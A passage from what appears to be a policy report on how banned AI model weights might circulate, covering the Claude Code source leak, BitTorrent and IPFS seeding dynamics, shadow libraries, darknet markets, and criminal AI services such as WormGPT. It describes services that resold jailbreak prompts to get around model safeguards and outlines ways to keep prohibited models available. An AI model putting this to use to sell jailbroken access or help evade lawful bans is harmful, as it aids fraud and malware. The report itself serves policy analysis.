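The larger figure, 8,100, counts repositories, though press accounts often misdescribe it. Jenkins writes of 8,100 takedown notices, but GitHub processed only 2,661 notices of any kind in all of 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims*. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes the repositories as copies and adaptations of the leaked code, although Anthropic soon dropped its claim to almost 99 per cent of them. Nobody has published a reliable count of the real copies on GitHub or on private disks.

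The takedown had some effect on the direct copies, which PiunikaWeb found harder to locate by 1 April. People who searched for them also risked downloading malware posing as the leaked code, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code source leak exploited to spread malware* (2026).

By then a Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, had published a substitute on GitHub called Claw-Code. Jin had used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to rewrite the core of the program overnight in a different programming language, Python. The aim was to keep the information available without risking a takedown, according to a Wall Street Journal passage quoted on Slashdot (2026). Claw-Code soon had about 100,000 stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark. Futurism's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users' Vulgar Language* gives almost the same number for forks, so the two may have been confused. Neither figure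 measures how many people used the program.

*Vibe Coding* (2026), an academic review of AI-assisted programming, concludes that Anthropic's notices reached the direct copies but not the rewritten versions, which persisted on decentralised platforms outside American jurisdiction. One rewritten version, Claw-Code, was still available on GitHub itself on 30 April. There is less evidence about where the direct copies went after GitHub removed them.

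Anthropic's legal position may have been weak. American copyright protects only work with a human author, and by Anthropic's own account Claude Code had written most or all of its recent code. Jenkins thinks Claw-Code could still count as an adaptation that needs Anthropic's permission, but no court has decided either point. A similar doubt applies to model weights, because a training program produces them rather than a person. A government could ban a model by statute without owning it, so the copyright question would not arise.

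### Why nobody can rewrite weights

Jin's method works because a programmer or a coding agent can read source code, see what each part does, and write new code that does the same thing. An underground would therefore have little trouble keeping the software that runs its models. If a government suppressed one program, someone who had read its source could write a replacement within days.

Nobody can read a model's weights, work out what it has learned, and write that out afresh. The closest equivalent to a rewrite is distillation, which means training another model on the original's outputs. This requires computing power, a good starting model, and access to the original while it is still running somewhere. The result usually falls short of the original.

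Quantizing or fine-tuning a copied model hides it from automatic matching, but a law that covers derivatives still applies to it. Claw-Code's supporters could at least argue that it was an independent work, which would be much harder to argue for a quantized copy.

Acting quickly against a leak achieves more for weights than for code. If the authorities recover every copy of stolen weights within a day, the thieves have to start again. Recovering every copy of the Claude Code source would have achieved much less, because thousands of programmers had already read it and could use what they had learned.

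### Where the copies went, and how notice helped

Most of the known copying happened on large, lawful hubs. Civitai's archivists chose Hugging Face, and the people who found the Claude Code source put it on GitHub. LLaMA first spread by torrent, perhaps because whoever leaked it wanted to avoid a site that keeps records of its users, but within days other people were posting it to Hugging Face and GitHub. These hubs offer free storage, fast downloads and a ready audience, and their users already have accounts. Hardly anyone in these cases needed the protection from the police that an anonymous channel offers.

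After a national ban, the equivalent would be moving to a foreign hub such as ModelScope. Darknet markets and private groups would probably matter less while that hub carried the same files. None of these cases shows what people would do under a treaty that covered every major hub.

LLaMA and Claude Code spread without advance notice because their leaks made the news and interested people hurried to get copies. Notice matters more for obscure models that few people have saved. The deleted Civitai models averaged only a few hundred downloads each, and most would have had very few lasting copies. A few hundred volunteers with a few weeks' warning still saved at least a tenth of them. The 180 days in Senator Hawley's bill would give archivists far more time.

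Governments could reduce this effect by requiring hubs to stop offering the model on the day of the announcement, while giving people who already held copies several months to delete them. This works better for an emergency order than for ordinary legislation, because a bill is public for months before it becomes law, and anyone who follows the debate can download the model in that time.

The removals in all three cases relied on copyright notices or a website's own rules, and in practice someone who re-uploaded a file mainly risked losing a repository or an account. Criminal penalties would probably have deterred many uploaders. Deterrence matters a good deal when a handful of accounts do much of the uploading, as they did for the Civitai archive. If those few people had stopped, most of the files might never have reached Hugging Face. But because so few people were needed, uploaders in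 a country without such penalties could have done all of the work.

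## Peer-to-peer sharing: BitTorrent and IPFS

If every major hub removed a prohibited model, people who still wanted it would need to share very large files without a company hosting them. BitTorrent, which carried the leaked LLaMA weights, and the InterPlanetary File System (IPFS) are the best-studied systems for this. Neither relies on a central copy, so no single takedown removes a file. But a file is available only while someone who has it stays connected, which is a serious problem for a large model that few people want.

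### How BitTorrent works

BitTorrent software divides a file into pieces, often many thousands. The first person to share the file also publishes a small torrent file containing a hash, or fingerprint, of each piece. The downloader's software calculates the hash of every piece it receives and rejects the piece if the hash doesn't match the one in the torrent file. People can therefore accept pieces from strangers, but the hashes can't show whether the torrent's title is honest.

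To find people who have the file, the software usually contacts a tracker, a server that keeps a list of the computers in the swarm. The tracker replies with a random selection of their network addresses. Without a tracker, the software can use a distributed hash table (DHT), a directory spread across the users' own computers, each of which stores and maintains a small part.

Members of the swarm upload the pieces they already have while they download the rest. *Modeling and Performance Analysis of BitTorrent-Like Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Qiu and Srikant, 2004) describes how the software chooses which members to upload to. It uploads to the four who are sending it data fastest, and every 30 seconds it also picks one at random, which gives newcomers a chance to receive pieces. It requests the rarest pieces first, so that no piece is held by only one member for long. These rules reward people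 for uploading until they have the whole file. After that they gain nothing by staying as seeders, and BitTorrent has no built-in way to make them stay.

Because downloaders also upload, the capacity to distribute a file grows with demand. Suppose 1,000 people want a 500 GB model. A server that sends 1,000 megabits per second (Mbit/s) would need 46 days to supply them all. If each downloader can upload at 20 Mbit/s, together they have 20 times the server's capacity, and everyone could finish in a little over two days.

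### How long a large model takes to download

Qiu and Srikant wrote down a simple model of a swarm that gives the average download time. It is a fluid model, meaning that it treats the number of people as a smoothly changing quantity and ignores random ups and downs. It measures speed in complete copies of the file per hour and uses four quantities:

- c is the rate at which one person can download.
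- u is the rate at which one person can upload.
- g is the rate at which seeders leave, so the average seeder stays for 1/g hours.
- e is the sharing efficiency, from 0 (downloaders have nothing useful to give each other) to 1 (they can always use their full upload speed).

If nobody gives up partway and people arrive at a steady rate, the average download time is:

T = max{1/c, (1/e)(1/u − 1/g)}

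The first term is the time one copy takes to download at the full speed of a person's own connection. The second comes from balancing uploads against downloads. If people join at a rate of a per hour, then in a steady state they also finish at that rate, so there are a/g seeders on average. With x downloaders, the swarm uploads u(ex + a/g) copies an hour, which must equal a, the number of copies completed each hour. Solving for x and dividing by a gives the second term. The arrival rate cancels out, so in this model a torrent with ten times as many users is just as fast.

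Qiu and Srikant also estimated that e is roughly 1 − (ln N / N)^k, where N is the number of pieces and k is the number of other downloaders connected to each person. A 500 GB file split into 16 MB pieces has about 31,000 pieces, so e is above 0.999 even if each person is connected to only one other downloader. It is therefore reasonable to set e to 1 for large models.

A trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter is about 500 GB. If people have home connections of 200 Mbit/s down and 20 Mbit/s up, downloading a full copy takes 5.6 hours (1/c) and uploading one takes 55.6 hours (1/u). The table gives the average download time for different seeding times, with a 4 GB model for comparison.

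| Average time a seeder stays | 500 GB model | 4 GB model |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves at once | 55.6 hours | 27 minutes |
| 4 hours | 51.6 hours | 3 minutes |
| 24 hours | 31.6 hours | 3 minutes |
| 50 hours or more | 5.6 hours | 3 minutes |

People who fear prosecution disconnect sooner after they finish downloading, which raises g. For the large model, cutting the average stay from 50 hours to 24 makes every download take nearly six times as long. The small model downloads at full speed once seeders stay for 24 minutes, so most people downloading it would not notice the same cut.

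Leaving early also protects people less than they might expect. Someone has to upload every copy that is downloaded, so the average member must upload one full copy, which takes 55.6 hours at 20 Mbit/s. If members spend less of that time seeding, they have to spend more of it downloading. As long as upload speed is the bottleneck, the average member is connected, and visible to anyone watching the swarm, for 55.6 hours in total. One person can shorten their own exposure by leaving early, but the others then have to stay longer.

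Faster uploads would remove much of this problem. On fibre connections that upload at 200 Mbit/s, the large model takes 5.6 hours to download even if every seeder leaves immediately. A ban could slow downloads if people limited their upload speed to attract less attention. At 10 Mbit/s, with seeders staying 24 hours, the average download would take 87 hours.

Even the worst case in the table is a little over two days, which would put off casual users but not someone who badly wants the model. The greater risk to a large model is that its swarm stops working altogether, which the formula can't show because it assumes new people keep arriving.

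### When the seeders leave

*A performance study of BitTorrent-like peer-to-peer systems* found that the arrival rate of new peers falls exponentially after a torrent appears, so the file soon becomes hard to find and download. Interest in open-weight models also fades soon after release.

The most detailed measurements of what happens after a torrent is posted are old. In *Unraveling BitTorrent's File Unavailability*, Kaune, Cuevas Rumín and colleagues (2009) followed every new torrent on Mininova, then the largest BitTorrent site, for 38 days from December 2008. Of these 46,227 torrents, more than 38 per cent lost all their seeders within a month. The researchers studied 832 torrents more closely in the summer of 2009, checking every ten minutes which pieces each computer had. Three-quarters of seeders stayed for less than four hours after finishing their download.

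A swarm without seeders can still supply the whole file if its remaining members have every piece between them. This was true of 14 per cent of the seedless torrents in the closer study, mostly those with many downloaders who stayed connected. In the other 86 per cent, at least one piece was missing, so nobody could finish downloading. Download speeds collapsed and 89 per cent of the affected users gave up, which removed their pieces from the swarm and made recovery less likely.

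However, in 64 per cent of the torrents that lost their seeders, at least one seeder later returned. The gaps lasted 43 hours on average, and the periods of availability that followed lasted 13 hours. Kaune and colleagues think this happened mainly because many BitTorrent programs automatically rejoin old torrents when they start. After a ban, people afraid of the police would probably remove a prohibited model from the program, so fewer seeders would return by accident.

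These figures are a poor guide to the exact share of model torrents that would fail, because they come from films, music and software shared over much slower connections, mostly by people with little reason to fear arrest. But a 500 GB model is hundreds of times the size of a typical film file from 2009, and few people can run it, so a ban would probably leave the largest models worse seeded than most of the torrents in the study.

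A swarm quickly becomes unreliable as interest falls. The average number of seeders, n, is the number of people who finish downloading per hour multiplied by the hours each one stays connected. If finishing times are random, the chance that no seeder is connected at a given moment is exp(−n). If ten people finish each day and each stays for 24 hours, n is 10 and the chance is less than 0.01 per cent. If only one person finishes each day, n is 1 and the chance is 37 per cent, rising to 85 per cent if each person stays for only four hours. Real small swarms would do worse, because people can't finish while pieces are missing.

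A single seeder who leaves a computer on all year and uploads at 20 Mbit/s can send out about 158 complete copies of a 500 GB model. This is too slow for a mass audience but enough for a small community of people with the hardware to run it. Two or three people could therefore keep a rare large model available for years, and it could then disappear when they lose interest or the police find them.

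Communities can also give people a reason to seed. Private BitTorrent sites require members to upload in proportion to what they download, counted across all the site's files. Kaune and colleagues tested a similar idea by simulating 100 of their troubled torrents. When users just seeded each file for longer, the average seeding time had to rise from 3.4 to 34 hours to reach 99 per cent availability. When users instead earned credit for seeding anything they had ever downloaded, availability passed 99 per cent with no increase in average seeding time, though downloads were 22 per cent slower for 56 per cent of users. Private underground groups with similar rules would probably keep rare models available more reliably than open torrents would, but they would need records of who had uploaded what, which the police could seize.

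### Who publishes the files

BitTorrent has millions of users, but few of them publish new files. *Is Content Publishing in BitTorrent Altruistic or Profit-Driven?* (Cuevas, Kaune and colleagues, 2010) traced the publishers of more than 55,000 torrents on Mininova and The Pirate Bay. In its largest sample, from The Pirate Bay in April and May 2010, about 100 publishers accounted for two-thirds of the files and three-quarters of the downloads.

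That headline figure includes publishers of decoys, mainly anti-piracy agencies and people spreading malware. Without them, the top publishers accounted for 37 per cent of the files and 50 per cent of the downloads, using fewer than 100 usernames. Redistribution of uncensored models on Hugging Face is similarly concentrated.

About half of these top publishers used the files to advertise their own websites. The most important group, around 20 publishers, ran private BitTorrent sites that earned money from advertising, donations and paid memberships. This group accounted for 29 per cent of downloads. Cuevas and colleagues concluded that removing the profit-driven publishers would have a dramatic effect on open BitTorrent.

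The other half appeared to be volunteers. They accounted for 11.5 per cent of downloads. Many published music and e-books, which are small files that take little capacity to seed. The volunteers often asked others to help seed.

It is unclear how far the profit motive would carry over to prohibited models. A film site can attract millions of visitors and show them advertisements, but only a small fraction of them could use a large model. Volunteers would therefore probably do a larger share of the publishing than they did for films. If they behaved like the volunteers in 2010, they would mostly publish small models and leave the largest to a few people with fast connections.

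The uploader's connection matters most at the start, when one person has the only copy. At 20 Mbit/s, uploading one full copy of a 500 GB model takes 55.6 hours, and the torrent fails if the uploader disconnects before then. A rented server with a 1,000 Mbit/s connection takes 67 minutes. In the 2010 sample, 42 per cent of the top 100 publishers used hosting companies, and more than half of those used one French company, OVH. After a ban, renting such a server would be riskier than publishing from home in one respect, because hosting companies have customer records and obey court orders.

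### What IPFS stores, and for how long

IPFS uses content addressing, which means that a file's address, called a content identifier (CID), is calculated from the file itself. Anyone who has the file can supply it under the same address, and the recipient can check that it hasn't changed. An ordinary web address instead gives a file's location, and whoever controls that location can change or delete the file.

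*Design and Evaluation of IPFS* (Trautwein, Raman et al., 2022) describes how IPFS shares a file. When someone adds a file, their software cuts it into 256-kilobyte chunks, calculates a CID for each, and combines these into one CID for the whole file. Their computer then announces through a DHT that it can supply the file, by leaving a provider record with the 20 computers whose identifiers are closest to the CID. Someone who knows the CID searches the DHT for this record, connects to the provider and downloads the chunks.

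Trautwein and colleagues state that adding a file to IPFS neither copies it to other computers nor uploads it to a server. The file stays on the computer of the person who added it until somebody else downloads it. The provider record expires after 24 hours unless that computer renews it. The CID is permanent, which may be why many people believe the file is too, but nobody can download the file unless a computer that has it is connected.

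By default, a computer that downloads a file over IPFS also provides it to others, but it may delete its copy within hours to free up space. Someone who wants to keep a file available has to pin it, which means instructing their computer to keep the file and continue announcing it. People who can't leave a computer running often pay a hosting company, called a pinning service, to do this for them. A court can order a pinning service to delete a prohibited model, as it can any other host.

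Measurements show that little stays available for long without such help. Trautwein and colleagues found that computers stayed connected to the network for less than eight hours in 88 per cent of sessions and for more than 24 hours in only 2.5 per cent. For *The Cloud Strikes Back* (2023), Balduf, Keizer and colleagues recorded 290 million DHT messages over several months and saw the vast majority of CIDs on only one to three days. They concluded that people use IPFS mostly to transfer files and that a few cloud-based services provide the lasting storage.

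IPFS therefore has the same basic weakness as BitTorrent, and far fewer people use it. Cuevas and colleagues put BitTorrent's users in the hundreds of millions in 2010, while *Towards Decentralised Cloud Storage with IPFS* (Doan, Psaras and colleagues, 2022) reported more than 230,000 computers a week for IPFS. An underground network would probably use BitTorrent for most large models, and IPFS mainly where a stable link that several hosts can serve is worth the extra trouble.

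### Cloud hosts, gateways and blocking lists

How easily a government could put pressure on IPFS depends on who runs its computers. The two main studies appear to disagree about how much of the network is in the cloud. Trautwein and colleagues found that less than 2.3 per cent was, while Balduf and colleagues put the share at 79.6 per cent, with three companies hosting 51.9 per cent of the computers.

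Most of the disagreement comes from how the two teams counted. Both used a program that requests neighbours' addresses from each computer until no new ones appear. Trautwein and colleagues ran it more than 9,500 times and counted every distinct internet address they found across all runs. Home connections change their addresses often, so one household could be counted many times, while a cloud server was usually counted once. Balduf and colleagues counted each computer once per run and averaged over 101 runs.

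When they applied the older method to their own data, the cloud share fell to 39.9 per cent. They attribute the rest of the gap to the much larger number of runs in the earlier study, though cloud hosting may also have grown between 2021 and 2023. Their 79.6 per cent is the better estimate of what a government would find on a typical day. It leaves out home computers that can't accept incoming connections, because the program can't reach them, but about 80 per cent of the providers in this position also used a cloud computer to relay requests. *An Alternative to Crawlers* (2026) proposes estimating such shares statistically from what a few computers can see, which puts less load on the network.

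For a ban, the location of the files matters more than the location of the computers. Balduf and colleagues looked up the providers of 5.6 million CIDs that people had requested. Nearly 95 per cent had at least one provider in the cloud, but only 23 per cent were available solely from the cloud. If all the cloud companies had deleted their copies, about three-quarters of these files would still have had at least one provider, often a home computer that stayed online only briefly at a time. The files would have been harder to get, and many would probably have disappeared over the following weeks.

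Most people who follow an IPFS link use a gateway, a website that fetches the file from the network so that the visitor needs no special software. Gateways are few and easy to find. Balduf and colleagues found that 22 of the 83 gateways on a public list in 2023 worked, and that many of the gateways' addresses belonged to one company, Cloudflare. *Hello, won't you tell me your name?* (2025) identified ten gateways online.

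Some gateways keep blocking lists of CIDs that they refuse to fetch. As *Hello, won't you tell me your name?* points out, the lists differ between gateways, and blocking a file at a gateway does not remove it from IPFS. Visitors can try another gateway or install the IPFS software. A blocking list also needs a separate entry for every quantized or fine-tuned copy of a model. The lists would still stop many casual users, who rarely know of a second gateway, but would have little effect on anyone already running IPFS.

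Governments have more forceful options. During the 2017 Catalan independence referendum, Spain blocked the domain of a major gateway because a voting app relied on IPFS, according to Matter and Tran (2025), in *Network-level Censorship Attacks in the InterPlanetary File System*. Matter and Tran also simulated a hostile network operator diverting or dropping internet traffic. One operator could block 75 per cent of the files tested for more than 57 per cent of the computers requesting them, but could block only between 0.5 and 8 per cent of files for everyone. When all the computers shared the work of storing copies, the share of blocked requesters fell to about 20 per cent.

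Diverting traffic in this way would also disrupt lawful services that use the same cloud companies, so a democratic government would be unlikely to do it to block a model. Sridhar, Ascigil and colleagues (2023), in *Content Censorship in the InterPlanetary File System*, found an attack on the DHT that takes fewer resources and could make any chosen file impossible to retrieve. They reported it to the developers along with countermeasures, which detected 99.6 per cent of attacks in their tests and stopped all of those. A government could not count on such a flaw, because the next software update might fix it.

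### What an observer can see

Neither system hides its users by default. A BitTorrent tracker gives users' network addresses to anyone who requests them, because downloaders need them to connect. Kaune and colleagues collected 98 per cent of the addresses in the swarms they followed. Cuevas and colleagues found the publisher's address for about 40 per cent of files by joining each swarm as soon as the torrent appeared, when the publisher was often the only seeder. Investigators would have more than two days to do this if the publisher were uploading a large model from a home connection.

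IPFS exposes people who request files as well as those who supply them. Before a computer searches the DHT for a file, it asks all the computers it is connected to whether they have it. Balduf and colleagues ran a monitoring computer that recorded such requests for nine months. A police force could do the same and watch for the CIDs of prohibited models.

An IP address identifies an internet connection, not a person, so the police still have to get the subscriber's name from the internet company and then prove who used the computer. This takes time and usually a court order. Some users hide their addresses behind other services, and many more will live in countries that don't cooperate. Prosecuting each suspect therefore takes a lot of work, even though observation can easily produce long lists of them.

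The design also has downloaders upload pieces of the file to others, which may make them suppliers. This matters for laws like Britain's section 99, which does not cover possession. Someone who downloaded a fake-image tool from a website might commit no offence, but if they used BitTorrent, a court would have to decide whether uploading part of the file counts as supplying it. If it does, drafters could cover most BitTorrent users without banning possession.

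### Indexes and the shadow libraries

People also need a way to learn that a torrent or CID exists. A CID is a long string of letters and digits that nobody could guess or remember, and a DHT can find a file only for someone who already has its identifier. Users therefore depend on indexes, which are websites that list files by name. An index is small and easy to copy, but it needs a known address to be useful, and governments and courts can seize that address.

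Shadow libraries, which offer pirated books and research papers, are the closest long-running parallel. Library Genesis has operated since about 2008 and Sci-Hub since 2011, through repeated lawsuits and domain changes. Anna's Archive, a newer site, lets users search several such collections and distributes them as torrents, so volunteers can each store and seed a part.

Its largest recent release was a music collection. In late 2025 it published what it described as a backup of Spotify, with a planned size of 300 terabytes (TB) and about 86 million audio files, according to CNews' *Знаменитый поисковик по пиратским библиотекам проиграл суд издательствам* (2026). The same space would hold 600 models of 500 GB each, so storing every important open-weight model is no harder than projects that volunteers have already attempted.

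Whether such an archive lasts depends on how many people seed each part. Suppose 300 volunteers each store a different 1 TB part, and each has a 20 per cent chance of quitting within a year. About 60 parts would be lost. With four independent copies of each part, which would take 1,200 volunteers, the chance of losing each part falls to 0.2^4, or 0.16 per cent, and the expected loss is about half a part. Anna's Archive shows the number of seeders for each torrent, so volunteers can see which parts need help. Losing a part matters more for a model than for a library, because a model usually won't run if one of its weight files is missing, while a library still has its other books.

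Courts have repeatedly ruled against Anna's Archive but have not closed it. The music companies and Spotify won $322 million, and the site lost its domain under .pm, which belongs to the French territory of Saint Pierre and Miquelon. It quickly registered another under Greenland's .gl. In May 2026 a New York court awarded 13 book publishers a further $19.5 million (Lidgett, 2026, *'Shadow Library' Must Pay $19.5M To Publishers In Piracy Suit*). This was the maximum of $150,000 for each of 130 works. The operators did not appear in court, nobody has identified them, and CNews found no report that they had paid any damages.

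The Spotify collection disappeared from the site after the music judgment, though CNews notes that this may have been a coincidence. If the operators removed it under pressure, they gave up the collection that had attracted the most powerful opponents in order to protect the rest. An index of AI models might likewise drop the few models that governments cared about most and continue to list hundreds of others.

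Shutting down one index may also do little if others have copied it. WeLib, a younger site, was built on code and books taken from Anna's Archive, according to the publishers' complaint. The same 13 publishers sued it in June 2026. The court awarded them another $19.5 million on 9 November, according to the Association of American Publishers' statement *Publishers Applaud Default Judgment Against WeLib Pirate Site* (2026). The judge also ordered registries, registrars and hosting providers, including Cloudflare, to take the site's domains offline, Van der Sar reports in *Pirate Library WeLib Hit With $19.5m Default Judgment and Domain Takedown Order*. WeLib's operators are unidentified, so the publishers are again unlikely to collect the money.

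Shadow libraries are good evidence that a few anonymous people can keep an index running for years despite well-funded civil lawsuits. They are weaker evidence that an index could survive a criminal ban, because their readers have had little reason to fear prosecution, and registrars and hosting companies would probably act faster against a site that governments considered dangerous.

They also have a more dependable audience than an archive of old models would. A textbook from 2015 is still useful, any phone can open it, and new students look for it every year. Most people stop using an AI model when a better one comes out. Volunteers might still preserve old models as history. But if lawful models keep improving, fewer people each year would want to download the old ones, so there would be fewer new seeders.

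## Darknet markets and the sale of prohibited models

People could sell prohibited models instead of giving them away. Drug dealers have traded on darknet markets since 2011 despite repeated police raids, but model weights would probably sell badly there because anyone who buys a copy can pass it on to everyone else. Sellers could make more money by running models for customers who lack the hardware, which is how most existing criminal AI services work.

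### How a darknet market works

A darknet market is a website that people reach through an anonymity network, usually Tor, which hides the locations of both the users and the site by passing traffic through several relays. Vendors list their goods much as they would on eBay, customers pay in cryptocurrency, and drugs arrive by ordinary post. Most operators sell nothing themselves and take a commission, typically a few per cent of each sale.

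Buyers and vendors can't sue each other, so the market needs a substitute for the courts. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual one, escrow. A service holds the buyer's payment and releases it to the vendor once the buyer confirms that the goods have arrived. If they don't arrive, the buyer can get a refund. Buyers also leave reviews, so a vendor with hundreds of good ones has something to lose by cheating.

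Escrow gives less protection against a dishonest operator, who may be able to carry out an exit scam by closing the market and keeping the money. In 2013 the administrator of Sheep Marketplace disappeared with $100 million. Of the 31 markets that ElBahrawy and colleagues studied, 12 ended in exit scams, 9 ended in police raids, 3 closed voluntarily and 7 were still running in 2019.

Escrow would work less well for weights than for parcels. A customer could download the file, claim it was faulty and demand a refund, and the vendor couldn't take the file back. Subscriptions avoid some of this trouble because customers can pay monthly and cancel if the service is bad.

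### Why weights are hard to sell

The price of a leaked model would fall quickly because buyers don't use up weights as they do drugs, and can resell copies. Suppose a vendor sells a model for $1,000. The first buyer can resell it for $500 and recover half the cost, the next can ask $250, and every sale creates another competitor. The price soon falls to whatever covers the trouble and risk of sending a file, or to zero if volunteers share it too.

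Volunteers already supply uncensored models for free. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 of them on Hugging Face and found that a third were also on at least one of five smaller hubs. If a ban cleared the hubs, sellers would have a market, but only until torrents of the same files became easy to find.

A vendor can charge more when buyers benefit from keeping a product to themselves. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of cybercrime forums, describes how developers sell attack scripts while they work well, and how the scripts become free once they have lost much of their effect. Wide use makes a script less effective because defenders learn to block it. Copying a model doesn't make its writing worse, so buyers have less reason to keep it to themselves.

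The main exception would be early access to a leaked model far better than any legally available one. A criminal group might pay a great deal to be one of the few with a copy, and would then keep it secret. Such a sale could make the seller rich while giving the rest of the underground almost no new access.

### What sellers could charge for

Sellers of cybercrime tools have faced a similar problem. Hughes and colleagues explain that the early tools were hard to use, so a second trade developed in helping customers set them up. Sellers then found it more profitable to keep the tools and charge customers to use them, with help included. Researchers call this cybercrime-as-a-service.

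A seller of prohibited models could offer hosted access, keeping the weights on a server and charging by the message or the month. Customers would never receive a file they could pass on, and they wouldn't need a powerful computer. This might be the only way most people could use the largest models.

Sellers could also offer custom fine-tuning, but they can't easily keep a model exclusive once the customer has the file. Venice.ai, a lawful company, commissioned an uncensored version of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model from a well-known maker of such models, and 10a Labs found 73 repackaged copies of that version on Hugging Face. Venice can still charge for running uncensored models, including one that costs $0.20 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

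Vendors might also sell technical support, or computers with a prohibited model already installed. The computer itself would normally be legal, so ordinary shops would compete on price unless chip controls had created a smuggling trade. The buyer would mostly be paying the vendor to find and install the model.

### Risks and prices

"Risks and Prices" (1986), by the drug-policy researchers Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman, sets out the standard theory of how enforcement affects an illegal market. Drugs such as cocaine and heroin cost little to produce. Most of the street price compensates people in the supply chain for the risk of prison, violence or losing the goods. Police rarely stop the supply, but they raise these risks. Sellers then charge more, and the higher price reduces use, as a tax would.

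A simple formula shows the idea. Let p be a seller's yearly chance of punishment, L the payment that would make the seller willing to accept that punishment, and Q the number of sales a year. Then:

extra price per sale = p × L ÷ Q

If p is 5 per cent and L is $200,000, the seller needs an extra $10,000 a year. A drug dealer who makes 500 sales a year has to add $20 to each. Selling more means handling more drugs and meeting more customers, or paying helpers who also want compensation for risk, so the extra charge per sale doesn't fall far as the business grows. Someone who publishes a file can supply 10,000 people for the same $10,000, or $1 each, and a volunteer does it without charging the extra $1.

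Reuter and Kleiman also argued that pressure on smugglers has little effect on street prices, because drugs are still fairly cheap when they enter the country. If the import price is a tenth of the street price, doubling it raises the street price by only about a tenth. The closest equivalent to the smuggler is the person who first leaks or publishes a model. Deterring that person can keep the model from getting out, but once copies circulate, making leaks riskier doesn't raise the cost of the next copy.

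The theory fits hosted services much better. A host has to take payments, run powerful computers and stay reachable every day, so each new customer brings more work and exposure. Customers who want help with ordinary writing or code can also switch to a lawful model, whereas an addicted drug user may keep buying at a much higher price. A modest price rise could therefore drive away most of an underground host's customers, except those who want something that lawful models refuse to do.

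Prices could also indicate whether enforcement is working. Hughes and colleagues found a 2023 advertisement for fake nude images at $1 each, or $75 for 90, and suggest tracking such prices to measure how well developers' safeguards work. Tracking the price of hosted access could serve the same purpose after a ban. The method would be of little use for free files, because the main burdens on their users are time and legal risk.

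### What criminal AI services have sold

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the most detailed study of these services, covers their first boom, in 2023. The researchers collected 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums. Only 25 of the listings advertised AI services for crime, such as writing malicious code or phishing emails, and these covered 14 services from 11 vendors. The researchers also found 198 free chatbots that could do similar things, about 14 times the number of paid services. These were on Poe and FlowGPT, two ordinary websites where people publish chatbots.

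The researchers bought seven of the 14 services and obtained two more as free samples. Several consisted of jailbreak prompts (text written to get around a model's safeguards) or relied on them.

| Service | Advertised price | What it used | Status in March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompts | Available |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompts | Available |
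| XXXGPT | $90 a month | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | Available |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | Website down |
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | Website down |
| WolfGPT | $150 | OpenAI's Davinci-002 | Stopped |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | OpenAI's Davinci-003 | Stopped |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | OpenAI's Davinci-003 | Stopped |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | An uncensored version of Llama 2 | Available |

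Of the seven services whose underlying model the researchers identified, six used one of OpenAI's closed models and one, FreedomGPT, used an open-weight model. When OpenAI retired the two Davinci models in January 2024, the three services that depended on them stopped working. A host with its own copy of a prohibited model would not depend on a provider to keep the model available, so the short lives of these services are a poor guide to how long such a host would last.

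The best-known service, WormGPT, was not among the nine. Lin and colleagues found that two of its cryptocurrency addresses received 84 payments totaling $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023. They also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never received access to any of them. Forum users made similar complaints about WormGPT, so part of its revenue probably came from cheating customers.

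Even the services that worked were often poor. The nine services produced 50 programs meant to exploit two known software flaws, but only 22 of the programs compiled and none worked. In a survey, people recognised 78 per cent of the services' phishing emails as phishing, compared with 69 per cent of older phishing emails written without AI. These results reflect 2023 models, and a service built on a current open-weight model would do better.

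These sellers also made little use of the darknet. They advertised on open forums as well as on two darknet markets, and some took orders through commercial payment and web-hosting companies. A demonstration of XXXGPT stayed on Poe for at least eight months in breach of the site's rules. After a ban, companies like these would have a much stronger reason to remove the sellers, who would then need darknet markets or private channels.

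Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a more openly commercial trade. They found 52 web applications that ran uncensored open-weight models, of which 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. About 37 per cent of the applications sold subscriptions, 35 per cent sold credits, and the rest were free.

One of them, Muah.AI, had more than 14,000 active users, according to its Discord page. Subscriptions cost between $19.99 and $99.99 a month. The researchers found 183 accounts that reported paying, which they treat as a minimum. At the lowest price, monthly revenue could be anywhere from about $3,700, if only those 183 accounts paid, to about $280,000, if 14,000 users did.

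Muah.AI had renamed two free models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, which hid their origin. Many customers could have run these models at home, but they paid for convenience, ready-made characters and, at higher prices, voice calls and stronger models such as GPT-4. Hosted access can therefore sell even when the weights are free, at least to people who want entertainment.

It is harder to charge technically skilled customers for access to uncensored models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* also covers 32 listings about these models on three underground forums. Twenty of the listings promoted applications. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a free replacement, and together they recommended 60 models. Sellers of hosted access would therefore be competing with free alternatives that their own customers recommend to each other.

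### How much criminals want these services

Hughes and colleagues found much less demand for AI tools built for crime than press coverage in 2023 had suggested. They examined 97,895 forum discussions that mentioned AI, dating from November 2022 to December 2025. Much of the interest in these tools consisted of requests for free access, speculation and complaints that the code didn't work. Discussion of the tools has declined since early 2024. People claiming to have developed one widely reported service admitted that it ran on GPT-J 6B, an open-weight model, and that a jailbroken ChatGPT would do as well or better.

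The number of discussions about AI is uncertain. A program that sorted discussions by topic never found more than 100 a month about AI, but it left 44 per cent of those on six dedicated AI boards unsorted. The finding of weak demand rests more on the 3,203 discussions that the researchers selected for close reading.

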